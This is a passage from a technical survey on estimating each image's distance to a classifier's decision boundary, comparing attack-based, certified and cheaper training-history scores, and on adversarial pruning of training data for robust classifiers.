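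Certificates are most useful to a developer who wants to keep only safe images, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable image look safe and a valid certificate can't. Complete verifiers narrow the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) notes that inputs that barely pass may need many splits. Much of the computing time may therefore go to images whose distance is slightly above the budget being tested.

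### Counting PGD steps

GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to examples near the boundary, uses a measure that takes much less computation. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) scores each example by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps needed to change the model's prediction. The program checks the prediction before each step and adds one to $\kappa$ if the prediction is still correct. An image that the model already gets wrong scores 0, and one that is still classified correctly at every check scores $K$, the maximum number of steps. Adversarial training runs PGD anyway, so counting the steps adds almost no computation.

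The paper treats $\kappa$ times the step size $\alpha$ as an approximate distance. With a step of 2/255, an image that crosses the boundary after three steps is at most 6/255 from it in ℓ∞. But under the usual settings of 10 steps and a budget of 8/255, a $\kappa$ of 10 would imply a distance of 20/255, even though the attack never moves the image more than 8/255. The attack can reach that limit in four steps, so a $\kappa$ above four shows only that it searched for longer.

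The count is also coarse, because ten steps allow only 11 different scores for 50,000 images. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood PGD on the network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially, so nearly half would tie for the top score, and a developer could not pick out the safest 20%.

In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) plotted the counts for CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10 and found that the top group mixed safe images with a small share of vulnerable ones. Some mixing is unavoidable because the algorithm doesn't check the prediction after the last step. An image that crosses the boundary on step 10 therefore gets the same score as one that never crosses.

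Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the count depends on the attack's path. They ran up to 50 steps of PGD on one image. The loss stopped rising at about step 14 and the prediction never changed, so the image scored 50, the safest possible score. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step length took a very similar path but kept going and changed the prediction at step 15, which lowered the score to 14 for the same image and model. They do not report how often PGD stalls like this. They propose replacing the count with a margin between predicted probabilities.

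DeepFool's result also depends on the path it takes, but the size of any perturbation that changes the prediction is a valid upper bound on the point's distance to the decision boundary. A stalled attack that returns a count of 50 doesn't provide such a bound.

### Cost and error

The costs below come from different networks and hardware, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Measure | Cost per image | Main error |
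|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (ℓ2) | About 500 passes in AttackBench | Distance too long, often by a lot |
| FAB, ten restarts | 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 | Distance too long, usually by less |
| Best of several attacks | 4,000 to 12,000 passes | Distance probably slightly too long |
| Fast-Lin certificate | Up to tens of seconds on small networks | Distance too short, by 2 to 3 times on small networks |
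| Complete verification | Minutes or more per budget tested | May not finish |
| PGD step count, 10 steps | 20 passes, or almost free during adversarial training | Many ties, and false safety when PGD stalls |

For choosing data, the size of the error matters less than how much it varies from image to image. An attack that overestimates every distance by 30% still ranks the images correctly.

### Do the rankings agree?

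Different attacks on the same network rank images similarly. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured the smallest successful perturbation of each image with a single-step attack and with PGD, using three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two attacks' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 to 0.95, where 1 means identical order. For three attacks that work quite differently, the correlation was still at least 0.82. A crude attack may therefore be enough to sort images roughly, though many images near a cut-off could still fall on the other side of it with a different attack. The choice of attack can also matter in practice. Nayak and colleagues identified misclassified images better from distance alone when they estimated it with DeepFool than with PGD.

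The evidence across architectures is less direct. Raina and Gales trained detectors on the internal representations of three networks to predict which images would be easy to attack, then tested them on a fourth architecture, a wide ResNet. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged with the share of true cases found. F1 was 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 for easily attacked images, but only 0.44 and 0.39 for very robust ones. These figures depend on how common each kind of image is, because flagging everything gives a high F1 when most images qualify.

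The best F1 for identifying images that were easy to attack on the wide ResNet but on none of the other three networks was below 0.02. Flagging every image would have scored higher if such images had made up even 1% of the test set, so they must have made up less than that. Nearly all the images that were vulnerable on the wide ResNet were therefore vulnerable on at least one of the other networks.

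The random seed used in training can change distances a great deal. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed and had almost the same accuracy, about 99.5%. At a budget of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. A label of "safe at this budget" may therefore not carry over to a retrained network. The ranking of images by distance might still carry over, because one network's distances could all be shorter than another's without changing the order. Le and Cao do not compare rankings.

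*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which convolutional networks had very similar decision boundaries across seeds. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that networks with different initial weights had adversarial examples scattered in different places around the same image. These findings can both be true if the boundary stays at a similar distance from the image but its nearest point moves. Neither paper reports whether distances measured on one network rank images in the same order as distances measured on another. Training two networks from different seeds, running the same attack on the same images, and correlating the distances would test this directly with fairly little compute.

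## Cheaper scores: margins, gradients and training history

Running an accurate attack on every training image can take more computation than the training that a developer wants to shorten, so most selection methods rank images by a score that takes less computation. Some scores use the model's output for an image, others use a record of how the model learned it, and one compares the model's outputs for the image and an altered copy. None of these scores gives the image's distance to the decision boundary or a bound on it.

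### Scores from the model's output

The logit margin takes a single forward pass:

$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

The margin is positive for a correctly classified image and negative for a misclassified one. It is only the numerator of the distance formula and leaves out how steeply the scores change around the image. Its scale can also differ between classes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the margin averages 10 for one class and 100 for another, so a single ranking would mostly compare classes rather than images.

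To put all images on one scale, they turn the logits into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to 1, and define three probabilistic margins:

$$PM^{nat} = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$
$$PM^{adv} = p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x+\delta)$$
$$PM^{dif} = p_y(x) - p_y(x+\delta^{(\kappa)})$$

The natural margin uses the unaltered image and takes one forward pass. The adversarial margin uses the image after a full PGD attack, which adversarial training runs anyway. Both margins range from −1 to 1. The difference margin ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the true class's probability has fallen by step $\kappa$, the attack step at which the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues treat a high value of any of the three as a sign of safety.

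A low difference margin does not reliably indicate vulnerability among the safest images. If an attack never succeeds, $\kappa$ is the maximum number of steps, and a very stable image's probability might fall only from 0.95 to 0.90. Its score of 0.05 would rank it as more vulnerable than an image whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40. Wang and colleagues mainly tested the other two margins.

They also describe their margins as independent of the attack's path, unlike the PGD step count. The adversarial margin depends only on where the attack ends, but a PGD run that stalls will end in the wrong place and make the image look safer than it is. The choice of attack may also matter a great deal. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) found that few CIFAR-10 training images were among the most vulnerable 20% under all three measures it compared, which included one based on PGD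 and one on the Carlini–Wagner attack. Raina and Gales found much closer agreement between attacks, but they ranked all the samples in each dataset by the smallest successful perturbation. Two rankings can agree well overall and still differ about the top fifth, though that probably explains only part of the difference between the two findings.

Probabilities also have a drawback, which is that they compress large logit margins. With two classes, $PM^{nat} = \tanh(M/2)$, so logit margins of 10 and 20 become 0.9999 and 0.999999996. The order is the same, but a method that weights images by the score gives the two nearly equal weights. With more classes, even the order can change. An image with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has a natural margin of 0.76, while one with logits of 2.2, 0 and 0 has a larger logit margin but a natural margin of 0.73.

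Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use the natural margin too, although they call it a logit margin. They propose a second score that takes all the classes into account:

$$d_{std} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - p_y)^2}$$

A low value means that the true class hardly stands out, which Fakorede and colleagues take as a sign of vulnerability.

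Other methods use the loss, $-\log p_y$, or the predictive entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Asante and colleagues describe one of each. Informed Data Selection ranks the examples in each minibatch by loss, and Subset Adversarial Training ranks the training set by entropy, using a standard classifier trained beforehand. Entropy needs no label, so it cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. Here are the scores for three images with ten classes:

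| Model's probabilities | Loss | Natural margin | Entropy | $d_{std}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class 0.91, the rest 0.01 each | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| True class 0.28, the rest 0.08 each | 1.27 | 0.20 | 2.17 | 0.19 |
| One wrong class 0.91, the rest 0.01 each | 4.61 | −0.90 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The model gets the last image wrong without any attack. Loss and the natural margin rank it as the most vulnerable, but entropy ranks it level with the safest image, and $d_{std}$ puts it in the middle.

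Feng, Fan and Sun (2025), in *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, also calculate vulnerability from a margin. They consider examples far from the boundary less important for robustness, so they filter the data by vulnerability for fast adversarial training, a group of methods that reduce the computation adversarial training needs.

### Scores from training history

A single output depends on the moment at which the developer looks at the model. Averaging over a training run gives a steadier score. EasyCore uses the average input gradient norm (AIGN), which Ramesh and colleagues define as

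$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)\big\|_2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's parameters at epoch $i$ of $N$. The gradient is the one an attacker would follow, and its norm measures how fast the loss rises when the image changes. For easy images it falls early and stays low. For hard images it stays high for much longer.

The link to distance is clearest with two classes. If the logit margin $M$ has a gradient of length $g$, then the loss gradient has length $g/(1+e^M)$, and the distance to the boundary is about $M/g$ as long as the network is roughly linear there.

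| Logit margin $M$ | Steepness $g$ | Loss gradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0045 | 0.1 |

The last two images are equally close to the boundary. Scored by loss gradient, one looks vulnerable, but the other looks safer than an image ten times farther away, because the loss is almost flat once the model is very confident. Averaging over epochs should help with such images, since the model was less confident about them early in training.

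Ramesh and colleagues support the use of input gradients with a lemma from earlier work. For any minibatch $X$ and weights $w$,

$$\|\nabla_X L\|_F \le k\,\|\nabla_w L\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $k$ depends on the inputs and the first layer's weights. The proof uses the chain rule, since both gradients pass through the first layer. If $k$ stays bounded, the input gradients must shrink as training converges and the weight gradients go to zero. The lemma covers a minibatch as a whole, though, so it does not establish that AIGN ranks individual images correctly.

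AIGN takes more computation than it appears to. Ramesh and colleagues train one model, save it after every epoch and compute every image's gradient at each checkpoint. Their standard CIFAR-10 training lasts 300 epochs. Scoring a run of that length would take about 600 forward and backward passes per image, slightly more than DeepFool took in AttackBench. A developer could avoid most of this computation by recording input gradients during the backward passes that training already makes. Ramesh and colleagues also argue that the ranking is a property of the dataset, so one run can serve many later models.

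Lee and colleagues use the accumulated 0-1 loss, the number of times during training that the model gets the example wrong:

$$A(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{k}_i(x) \neq y\big]$$

where $\hat{k}_i(x)$ is the class that the model predicts at epoch $i$. The training program needs only to record predictions it already makes. But 100 epochs allow only 101 different scores, and every image that the model never gets wrong scores zero, however close it is to the boundary.

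EL2N, from *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), measures the size of the error in the model's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - \mathbf{y}\|_2$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the average is over models. The three images in the table of output scores would get 0.09, 0.76 and 1.34. EL2N is a cheap stand-in for GraNd, the expected length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights:

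$$\mathrm{GraNd}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\psi_k\Big\|_2$$

$\psi_k$ is the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to the weights. If these gradients were all the same length and at right angles, GraNd would be EL2N multiplied by that length. EL2N needs only forward passes and a short training run. The paper shows example images for EL2N scores from epoch 10 and for GraNd scores from before training.

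All of these scores can come from standard training. The average adversarial loss rank requires an attack in every epoch. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, average each example's loss under attack over all epochs, call the result $\bar{L}(x)$, and compare it with that of an example $\tilde{x}$ drawn at random from the same set:

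$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The hardest images have $d$ close to 0 and the easiest have $d$ close to 1. An image with $d = 0.1$ is easier than only a tenth of the others. Computing the rank takes a full run of adversarial training, so using it saves time only if the developer can reuse the result.

Liu and colleagues say that reuse should work because the rank depends mainly on the data and the type of perturbation, and hardly at all on the architecture or the length of training. However, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, rejected two similar scores. One, based on the size of the loss gradient, varied significantly between trained models. The other, based on when a model learns each example, gave a different order when the architecture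 changed. They computed the gradient score from finished models, so the other scores may be more stable because they average over a whole training run.

### Scores from the neighbourhood

Asante and colleagues object to choosing images by margin or loss because these describe the model at a single point. They prove that for any threshold, however demanding, there is a classifier and a point with a margin above it, a loss as close to zero as you like, and a function around the point that is as steep as you like. The proof needs only a linear classifier with two logits. For a point $x_0$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, let

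$$f_1(z) = A - n\,(z - x_0)\cdot u \qquad\qquad f_2(z) = 0$$

At $x_0$ the margin is $A$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-A})$, so a large $A$ makes the point look safe. A step of length $t$ along $u$ changes the first logit by $nt$, so that logit's slope along $u$ is $n$. Since $n$ does not depend on $A$, the slope can be as large as we want.

The distance to the boundary is the ratio $A/n$, so neither the loss nor the slope $n$ alone determines vulnerability. With $A = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the loss is 0.00005, but the boundary is only 0.01 away. With $A = 10{,}000$ and the same slope, the boundary is 10 away.

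Their own score, augmentation-based local stability (ALS), measures steepness. They make an altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image by methods such as flipping, shifting, reshaping or erasing part of it, which should leave its true class the same. The score is the change in the logits divided by the change in the input:

$$\mathrm{ALS}(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}$$

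The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. A high score means an unstable neighbourhood.

Asante and colleagues prove that ALS never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant, provided that the altered copy lies within the neighbourhood:

$$\mathrm{ALS}(x) \le \mathrm{Lip}_r(x) = \max_{a \neq b} \frac{\|f(a) - f(b)\|}{\|a - b\|}, \qquad a, b \text{ within } r \text{ of } x$$

The constant is the maximum (strictly, the supremum) slope between any two points in the neighbourhood, and the original and its copy are one such pair. Including $\eta$ only lowers the score. A high ALS therefore proves that the function is steep somewhere nearby, but a low ALS doesn't rule this out, because the copy tests only one direction.

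The neighbourhood also has to be large. Erasing an 8 by 8 patch changes 192 colour values. If each changes by half the brightness range, the copy is about 6.9 away in ℓ2, or 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A slope measured over that distance may be a poor guide to the much smaller region an attacker can reach. A network that has learned to give flipped pictures the same logits will also get a low ALS for a flip, regardless of how vulnerable it is to attack.

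ALS takes two forward passes per image, one more than the margin, but Asante and colleagues report that margin-based selection was much slower. On CIFAR-10, it took about 100 minutes, compared with 16.1 for ALS with 20% of each minibatch perturbed and 18.7 for ordinary adversarial training. Computing the margin can't account for the extra time, which must come from the rest of the margin-based method or its implementation.

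### Evidence that the scores track vulnerability

Ramesh and colleagues ran the most direct test of AIGN. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by AIGN and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The target models were ResNet-18s given standard training on the full dataset, on the easiest 60% of it or on a random 60%. On the training images, accuracy under attack fell roughly linearly as AIGN rose, and it also fell on the test images. The perturbation budget was 8/2550, which is a tenth of the usual one and less than one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

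Part of that fall may not come from the attack, because robust accuracy also counts mistakes on unaltered images, and models make more mistakes on hard images. This matters most for the test images, which the models never saw in training. Repeating the test only on images that the models classify correctly before the attack would show how much of the trend comes from vulnerability.

Ramesh and colleagues also reduced the images' representations in the network's last hidden layer to two dimensions. The 10,000 images with the lowest AIGN lay at the centres of the class clusters, and the 10,000 with the highest lay at the edges, mixed in with other classes. This separation was much less clear after adversarial training.

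To support their claim that AIGN does not depend on the model, Ramesh and colleagues show that its distribution over CIFAR-10 is similar for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two different architectures. But similar distributions don't show that both models rank individual images in a similar order, which data selection requires. For that, they rely on earlier work. The distribution also changes with the training method. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training moved it towards higher values and left fewer images with low scores.

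Lee and colleagues used the accumulated 0-1 loss to pick out the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, then measured EL2N in models trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (out of 255). EL2N was low for the easy images at every budget, but rose considerably for the hard images as the budget grew. In the model trained at a budget of 8, attacking the images also raised EL2N more for the hard images than for the easy ones. The images that a model often gets wrong during training are thus the ones whose errors grow most under adversarial training and attack.

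Lee and colleagues explain why with a simple linear model, in which a hard example lies at distance $d_1$ from the boundary and an easy one at a greater distance $d_2$. They prove that an attack widens the gap between the two examples' loss gradients if $\epsilon$ is less than the average of the two distances and the hard example has the larger gradient to begin with. If the distances are 1 and 4 and the attacker can move each point 0.8 closer to the boundary, the error in the predicted probability rises from 0.27 to 0.45 for the hard example, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 for the easy one. However, the model defines a hard example as one near the boundary, so we can't use it to find out whether the hard examples in a real dataset are near it.

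Carlini and colleagues tested that more directly. They measured distance with a strong attack and compared it with four scores that use no attack:

- how much the prediction changes when the model trains further on held-out data
- how far an ensemble of models agrees
- the ensemble's average confidence
- how much privacy-protecting noise in training the example can withstand before models stop classifying it correctly

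All five scores were strongly correlated on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The change after further training tracked distance especially closely on the three smaller datasets, and Carlini and colleagues suggest using this change instead of distance where attacks are hard to define. On ImageNet, ensemble agreement and confidence tracked distance most closely.

There is less direct evidence for ALS. On CIFAR-10 at epoch 12, the median score was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was 0.66, so a small group of images scored much higher than most. The top 30% included images from every class. Neither fact shows that images with high scores are easier to attack, and Asante and colleagues argue for ALS from the robustness of the models they trained with it.

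### Hard to learn and close to the boundary

The two properties should tend to go together. An image near the boundary tends to have a small margin and therefore a high loss. The boundary also moves during training, so it will sometimes cross a nearby image and add to that image's count of mistakes. The two properties coincide exactly in the simplest case, a linear classifier trained adversarially on separable data under an ℓ2 budget. Liu and colleagues prove that this training converges to the boundary with the widest possible margin. The examples closest to that boundary have the highest loss, so they are also the hardest by Liu and colleagues' measure.

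In real datasets, examples are hard for several reasons. Liu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest images of each class in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The easiest images looked very alike, while the hardest were much more varied, and some of those were ambiguous or mislabeled. Some of the highest-scoring images in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* were blurry, were taken from strange angles or had unexpected backgrounds.

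An ambiguous image, such as a Fashion-MNIST sneaker that looks like an ankle boot, is probably both hard and close to the boundary. Any boundary between the two classes has to pass near it.

A mislabelled image can be hard even when it is far from the boundary. If a picture of a cat is labelled "truck" and the model keeps predicting "cat", each prediction counts as an error, and the picture accumulates a high 0-1 loss. It becomes close to the boundary only if the model later memorises the label, because the model then has to make a small pocket of "truck" around the picture.

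An atypical image can be clear and correctly labelled. Carlini and colleagues found that MNIST 1s written with serifs form a small group that models trained with strong privacy protection tend to miss, because the added noise hides patterns found in only a few examples. These digits still did well on other scores. Ordinary models can learn them, and they need not lie near a decision boundary.

Some easy images are also close to the decision boundary. On MNIST, the digit "1" has extremely high average confidence but a short distance to the boundary. A developer who used confidence to pick the safest digits would choose many "1"s, even though an attacker could get them misclassified with unusually small perturbations.

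These disagreements can help sort the hard examples. Carlini and colleagues looked for "memorised exceptions", which are images that an ensemble classifies confidently and in agreement, but that lie near the boundary and are not learned when training is noisy. In the Fashion-MNIST class "shirt", they found pictures that look like dresses, T-shirts and shorts. About 10% of the 5,000 images closest to the boundary met the definition, so a developer who discarded all 5,000 to remove bad labels would lose many other images too.

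## When removing points near another class makes a classifier more robust

Removing the training examples nearest the decision boundary moves the boundary, which can make the remaining examples either harder or easier to attack. A classifier with one input and two classes can show both outcomes. Suppose training puts a threshold midway between the closest pair of points from opposite classes, and the classifier predicts the negative class below it and the positive class above it. A point counts as robust if it is correctly classified and at least 1 away from the threshold.

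| | Separated classes | One stray negative |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives | −4, −3, −1 | −4, −3, 2 |
| Positives | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Threshold with all six points | 1 | 2.5 |
| Correct, robust | 6, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Threshold without the closest pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, robust (of the original six) | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

When the classes are separated, the points −1 and 3 set the threshold midway between them, at 1, and every point is at least 2 away from it. Removing that pair moves the threshold to 0.5, which is only 1.5 from −1. An attacker with a budget of 1.8 could not change any prediction before the removal, but can change the prediction for −1 afterwards. No removal could have increased the smallest distance, because the midway threshold already makes it as large as possible.

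In the other dataset, a negative lies at 2, next to the positives. The classifier fits it with a threshold of 2.5, which is only 0.5 from both 2 and 3. Removing those two points from training moves the threshold to 0.5. The classifier then gets the point at 2 wrong, but the point at 3 is now 2.5 from the threshold. Clean accuracy falls from 6/6 to 5/6, and robust accuracy at radius 1 rises from 4/6 to 5/6.

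How much the lost clean accuracy matters depends on why the stray point is there. If 2 is a mislabeled positive, the new threshold classifies it correctly and no accuracy is actually lost. If it is a correctly labeled but unusual negative, the classifier will also get similar test inputs wrong.

### Adversarial pruning

Dropping the closest pair also removed the point 3, an ordinary positive that was vulnerable only because of its neighbour. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proposed adversarial pruning, which removes the fewest training points needed to leave points with different labels at least $2r$ apart, for a chosen radius $r$. A classifier then trains as usual on the remaining points. Pruning needs no trained model, because it uses distances between training points instead of distances to a decision boundary.

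The factor of 2 comes from the boundary having to pass between the two points. Suppose a classifier gives $u$ and $v$ different labels and is robust at both with radius $r$. On the line segment from $u$ to $v$, the first $r$ has $u$'s label and the last $r$ has $v$'s label. These stretches can't overlap, so the points are at least $2r$ apart. If two points from different classes are less than $r$ apart, a classifier that labels both correctly is robust at neither with radius $r$, because an attacker can move either point to the other.

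To find the subset, Yang and colleagues build a conflict graph. Each training example is a vertex, and an edge joins any two examples that have different labels and are at most $2r$ apart. The task is to remove as few vertices as possible so that no edge remains. This is the minimum vertex cover problem, since a vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

For the data with the stray negative and $r = 1$, the graph has two edges, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. The point 2 is the only one whose removal deletes both edges, so pruning removes just that point. The threshold then moves to 0, midway between −3 and 3. The classifier gets five of the six original points right, and all five are at least 3 from the threshold. In the separated data, the closest points from opposite classes are 4 apart, so pruning at $r = 1$ removes nothing.

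With two classes, a computer can find the minimum cover quickly by finding a maximum matching, which is the largest set of edges that share no vertices. A cover must include at least one end of every edge in the matching, so it can't be smaller than the matching. When edges only run between two groups, as they do here, the minimum cover and the maximum matching are the same size. For $n$ points and $m$ edges, a standard algorithm finds the matching in time proportional to $m\sqrt{n}$, not counting the time to find the edges by comparing pairs of points.

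*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses the matching to compute an upper bound on the robust accuracy of any two-class model on a given dataset. In the example, the two edges share the point 2, so the largest matching has one edge. Any classifier must therefore fail to classify at least one of the six points robustly at radius 1, so the pruned classifier's 5/6 is the best possible.

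The problem is much harder with three or more classes. If three examples from different classes are all within $2r$ of each other, the largest matching has one edge, but two examples must be removed. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, prove that finding the fewest points to remove is NP-hard for three or more classes. They start with graphs in which every vertex has three neighbours, for which minimum vertex cover is already known to be hard. They colour the vertices with three colours so that neighbours always differ, then turn each vertex into a point labelled by its colour, with neighbours placed closer together than other pairs. Finding the fewest points to remove would then give a minimum vertex cover of the original graph.

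A greedy method repeatedly picks an edge and removes the points at both ends. This separates the classes and removes at most twice as many points as necessary, but it can also remove ordinary points. In the example, it could pick the edge from 2 to 3 and remove both points.

The benefit of separation is easiest to prove for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. If a point kept after pruning is moved by less than $r$, it is still closer to its original position than to any kept point with another label, all of which are more than $r$ away, so its prediction cannot change. Blum and Saless add that if any edge remains, no classifier that fits the remaining points can have a margin of $r$ at every one of them. The guarantee covers only the kept training points, not new inputs.

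### The best possible classifier at a given radius

For new inputs, the natural goal is to maximise robust accuracy over the whole data distribution. Yang and colleagues define the $r$-optimal classifier as the one that maximises astuteness, the probability that an input is classified correctly and lies at least $r$ from the boundary. Astuteness is the robust accuracy against a perfect attacker with a budget just under $r$.

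To construct the classifier, they choose a region $S_j$ of inputs to protect for each class $j$:

$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_K} \; \sum_{j=1}^{K} \int_{S_j} p(y=j \mid x)\, d\mu(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(S_j, S_k) \ge 2r \;\text{ for } j \neq k$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs, $p(y=j \mid x)$ is the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $j$, and $d$ is the shortest distance between two regions. The classifier predicts class $j$ everywhere within $r$ of the best region $S_j^*$.

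The proof that no classifier does better takes three steps:

1. For any classifier, collect the inputs at which it predicts class $j$ and is robust with radius $r$. By the argument about the straight line between two points, the collections for different classes are at least $2r$ apart, so they satisfy the constraint.
2. The classifier's astuteness is the sum in the formula, evaluated on these collections. It therefore cannot exceed the maximum.
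3. The $r$-optimal classifier reaches the maximum, because every input in $S_j^*$ is at least $r$ from any other prediction.

When $r = 0$ the constraint disappears, and the result is the Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the more likely class at each input and has the highest possible clean accuracy. For larger radii the two classifiers can differ greatly. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give an example like the alternating classes of Zhang and colleagues, where the more likely class keeps switching within every stretch of length $r$. In this example the Bayes optimal classifier has an astuteness of 0, while a constant classifier has an astuteness of 1/2.

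Adversarial pruning solves the same maximisation with the training set in place of the distribution, so the sum becomes the number of examples kept. If the training set is representative, the kept examples should lie roughly in the regions $S_j^*$. This explains why pruning might help with new inputs, but Yang and colleagues do not prove how close a trained classifier gets to the optimum.

### Experiments on nine small datasets

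Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets with 1-nearest-neighbour and 3-nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests. They reduced the images to 25 features, then scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. They measured distance in ℓ∞ and used $r = 0.3$ throughout. For each dataset, they used the same pruned version for all four classifiers.

For some classifiers, the attack can measure the exact distance from an input to the nearest point with a different prediction, which nobody can do at this scale for deep networks. A decision tree or a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier divides the input space into convex pieces and makes one prediction in each. The attack finds the closest point to the input in every piece that has a different prediction, then takes the closest of those. 3-nearest-neighbour classifiers and forests have too many pieces, so the attack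 searches only some of them.

The main measure is a ratio. It divides the average distance to the nearest successful perturbation after pruning by the same average before pruning, using 100 correctly classified test points for each classifier. All 36 ratios were above 1. They ranged from 1.04, for a random forest, to 4.69. The results for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier also show the cost:

| Dataset | Points removed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Distance ratio |
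|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 7% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 1.65 |
| Breast cancer | 2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.41 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 29% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.38 |
| Diabetes | 33% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 4.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 39% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 2.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 13% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 1.19 |
| Fourclass | 32% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 3.09 |
| Half-moons | 43% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 2.78 |
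| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 14% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 1.39 |

Clean accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, and half of that drop came from Fourclass. Each test set has only 200 examples, so a change of one or two points is two to four examples and could be due to chance. The largest distance ratios came with removing about 30% or more of the data.

A high ratio doesn't always indicate a useful classifier, because no attack can change the prediction of a classifier that gives every input the same class. At $r = 0.5$, the 3-nearest-neighbour classifier for diabetes did this and was right 66.0% of the time. At $r = 0.3$, pruning kept only nine more points, and the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier in the table also scored 66.0%, so it probably predicted the same class for almost every input.

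The ratio also leaves out points that a classifier gets wrong, so it can rise while robust accuracy stays the same or falls. In their tables, Yang and colleagues do not compare pruning with removing the same number of points at random. Random removal could also lengthen some distances, so part of the gain may not depend on which points were pruned.

The right radius varies by dataset. On the half-moons, pruning at $r = 0.1$ removed 15% of the points and raised the average distance by a factor of 2.60, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Increasing $r$ to 0.3 raised the factor only slightly, to 2.78, and lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points.

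For nearest neighbours, adversarial training, which here means adding perturbed copies of the training points, did worse than pruning. It shortened the average distance of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on eight of the nine datasets, probably because the copies brought points of different classes closer together. For decision trees, pruning beat a specialised defence called robust splitting on six datasets and lost on three. It lost heavily on MNIST 1s and 7s, with a ratio of 1.32 against 3.97 for robust splitting.

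### Keeping the points with reliable labels

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proposed an earlier pruning method in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They first proved that if both labels are possible around an input, the robustness radius of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier there shrinks to zero as the training set grows. More data brings more points of both classes into every small neighbourhood, so an attacker always has a point with the other label close by.

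Clean accuracy can stay high under the same conditions. If the Bayes optimal classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy approaches $1 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 82%. If the label noise is spread over all the inputs, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy approaches 0 at any fixed perturbation budget.

One remedy is to count the votes of more neighbours, so that they outvote stray points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that $k$ nearest neighbours become as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier if $k$ is at least on the order of $\sqrt{d\,n \log n}$, for $n$ training points with $d$ features. Ignoring constant factors, that would be about 41,000 neighbours for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They judged such large values of $k$ impractical and pruned the data instead.

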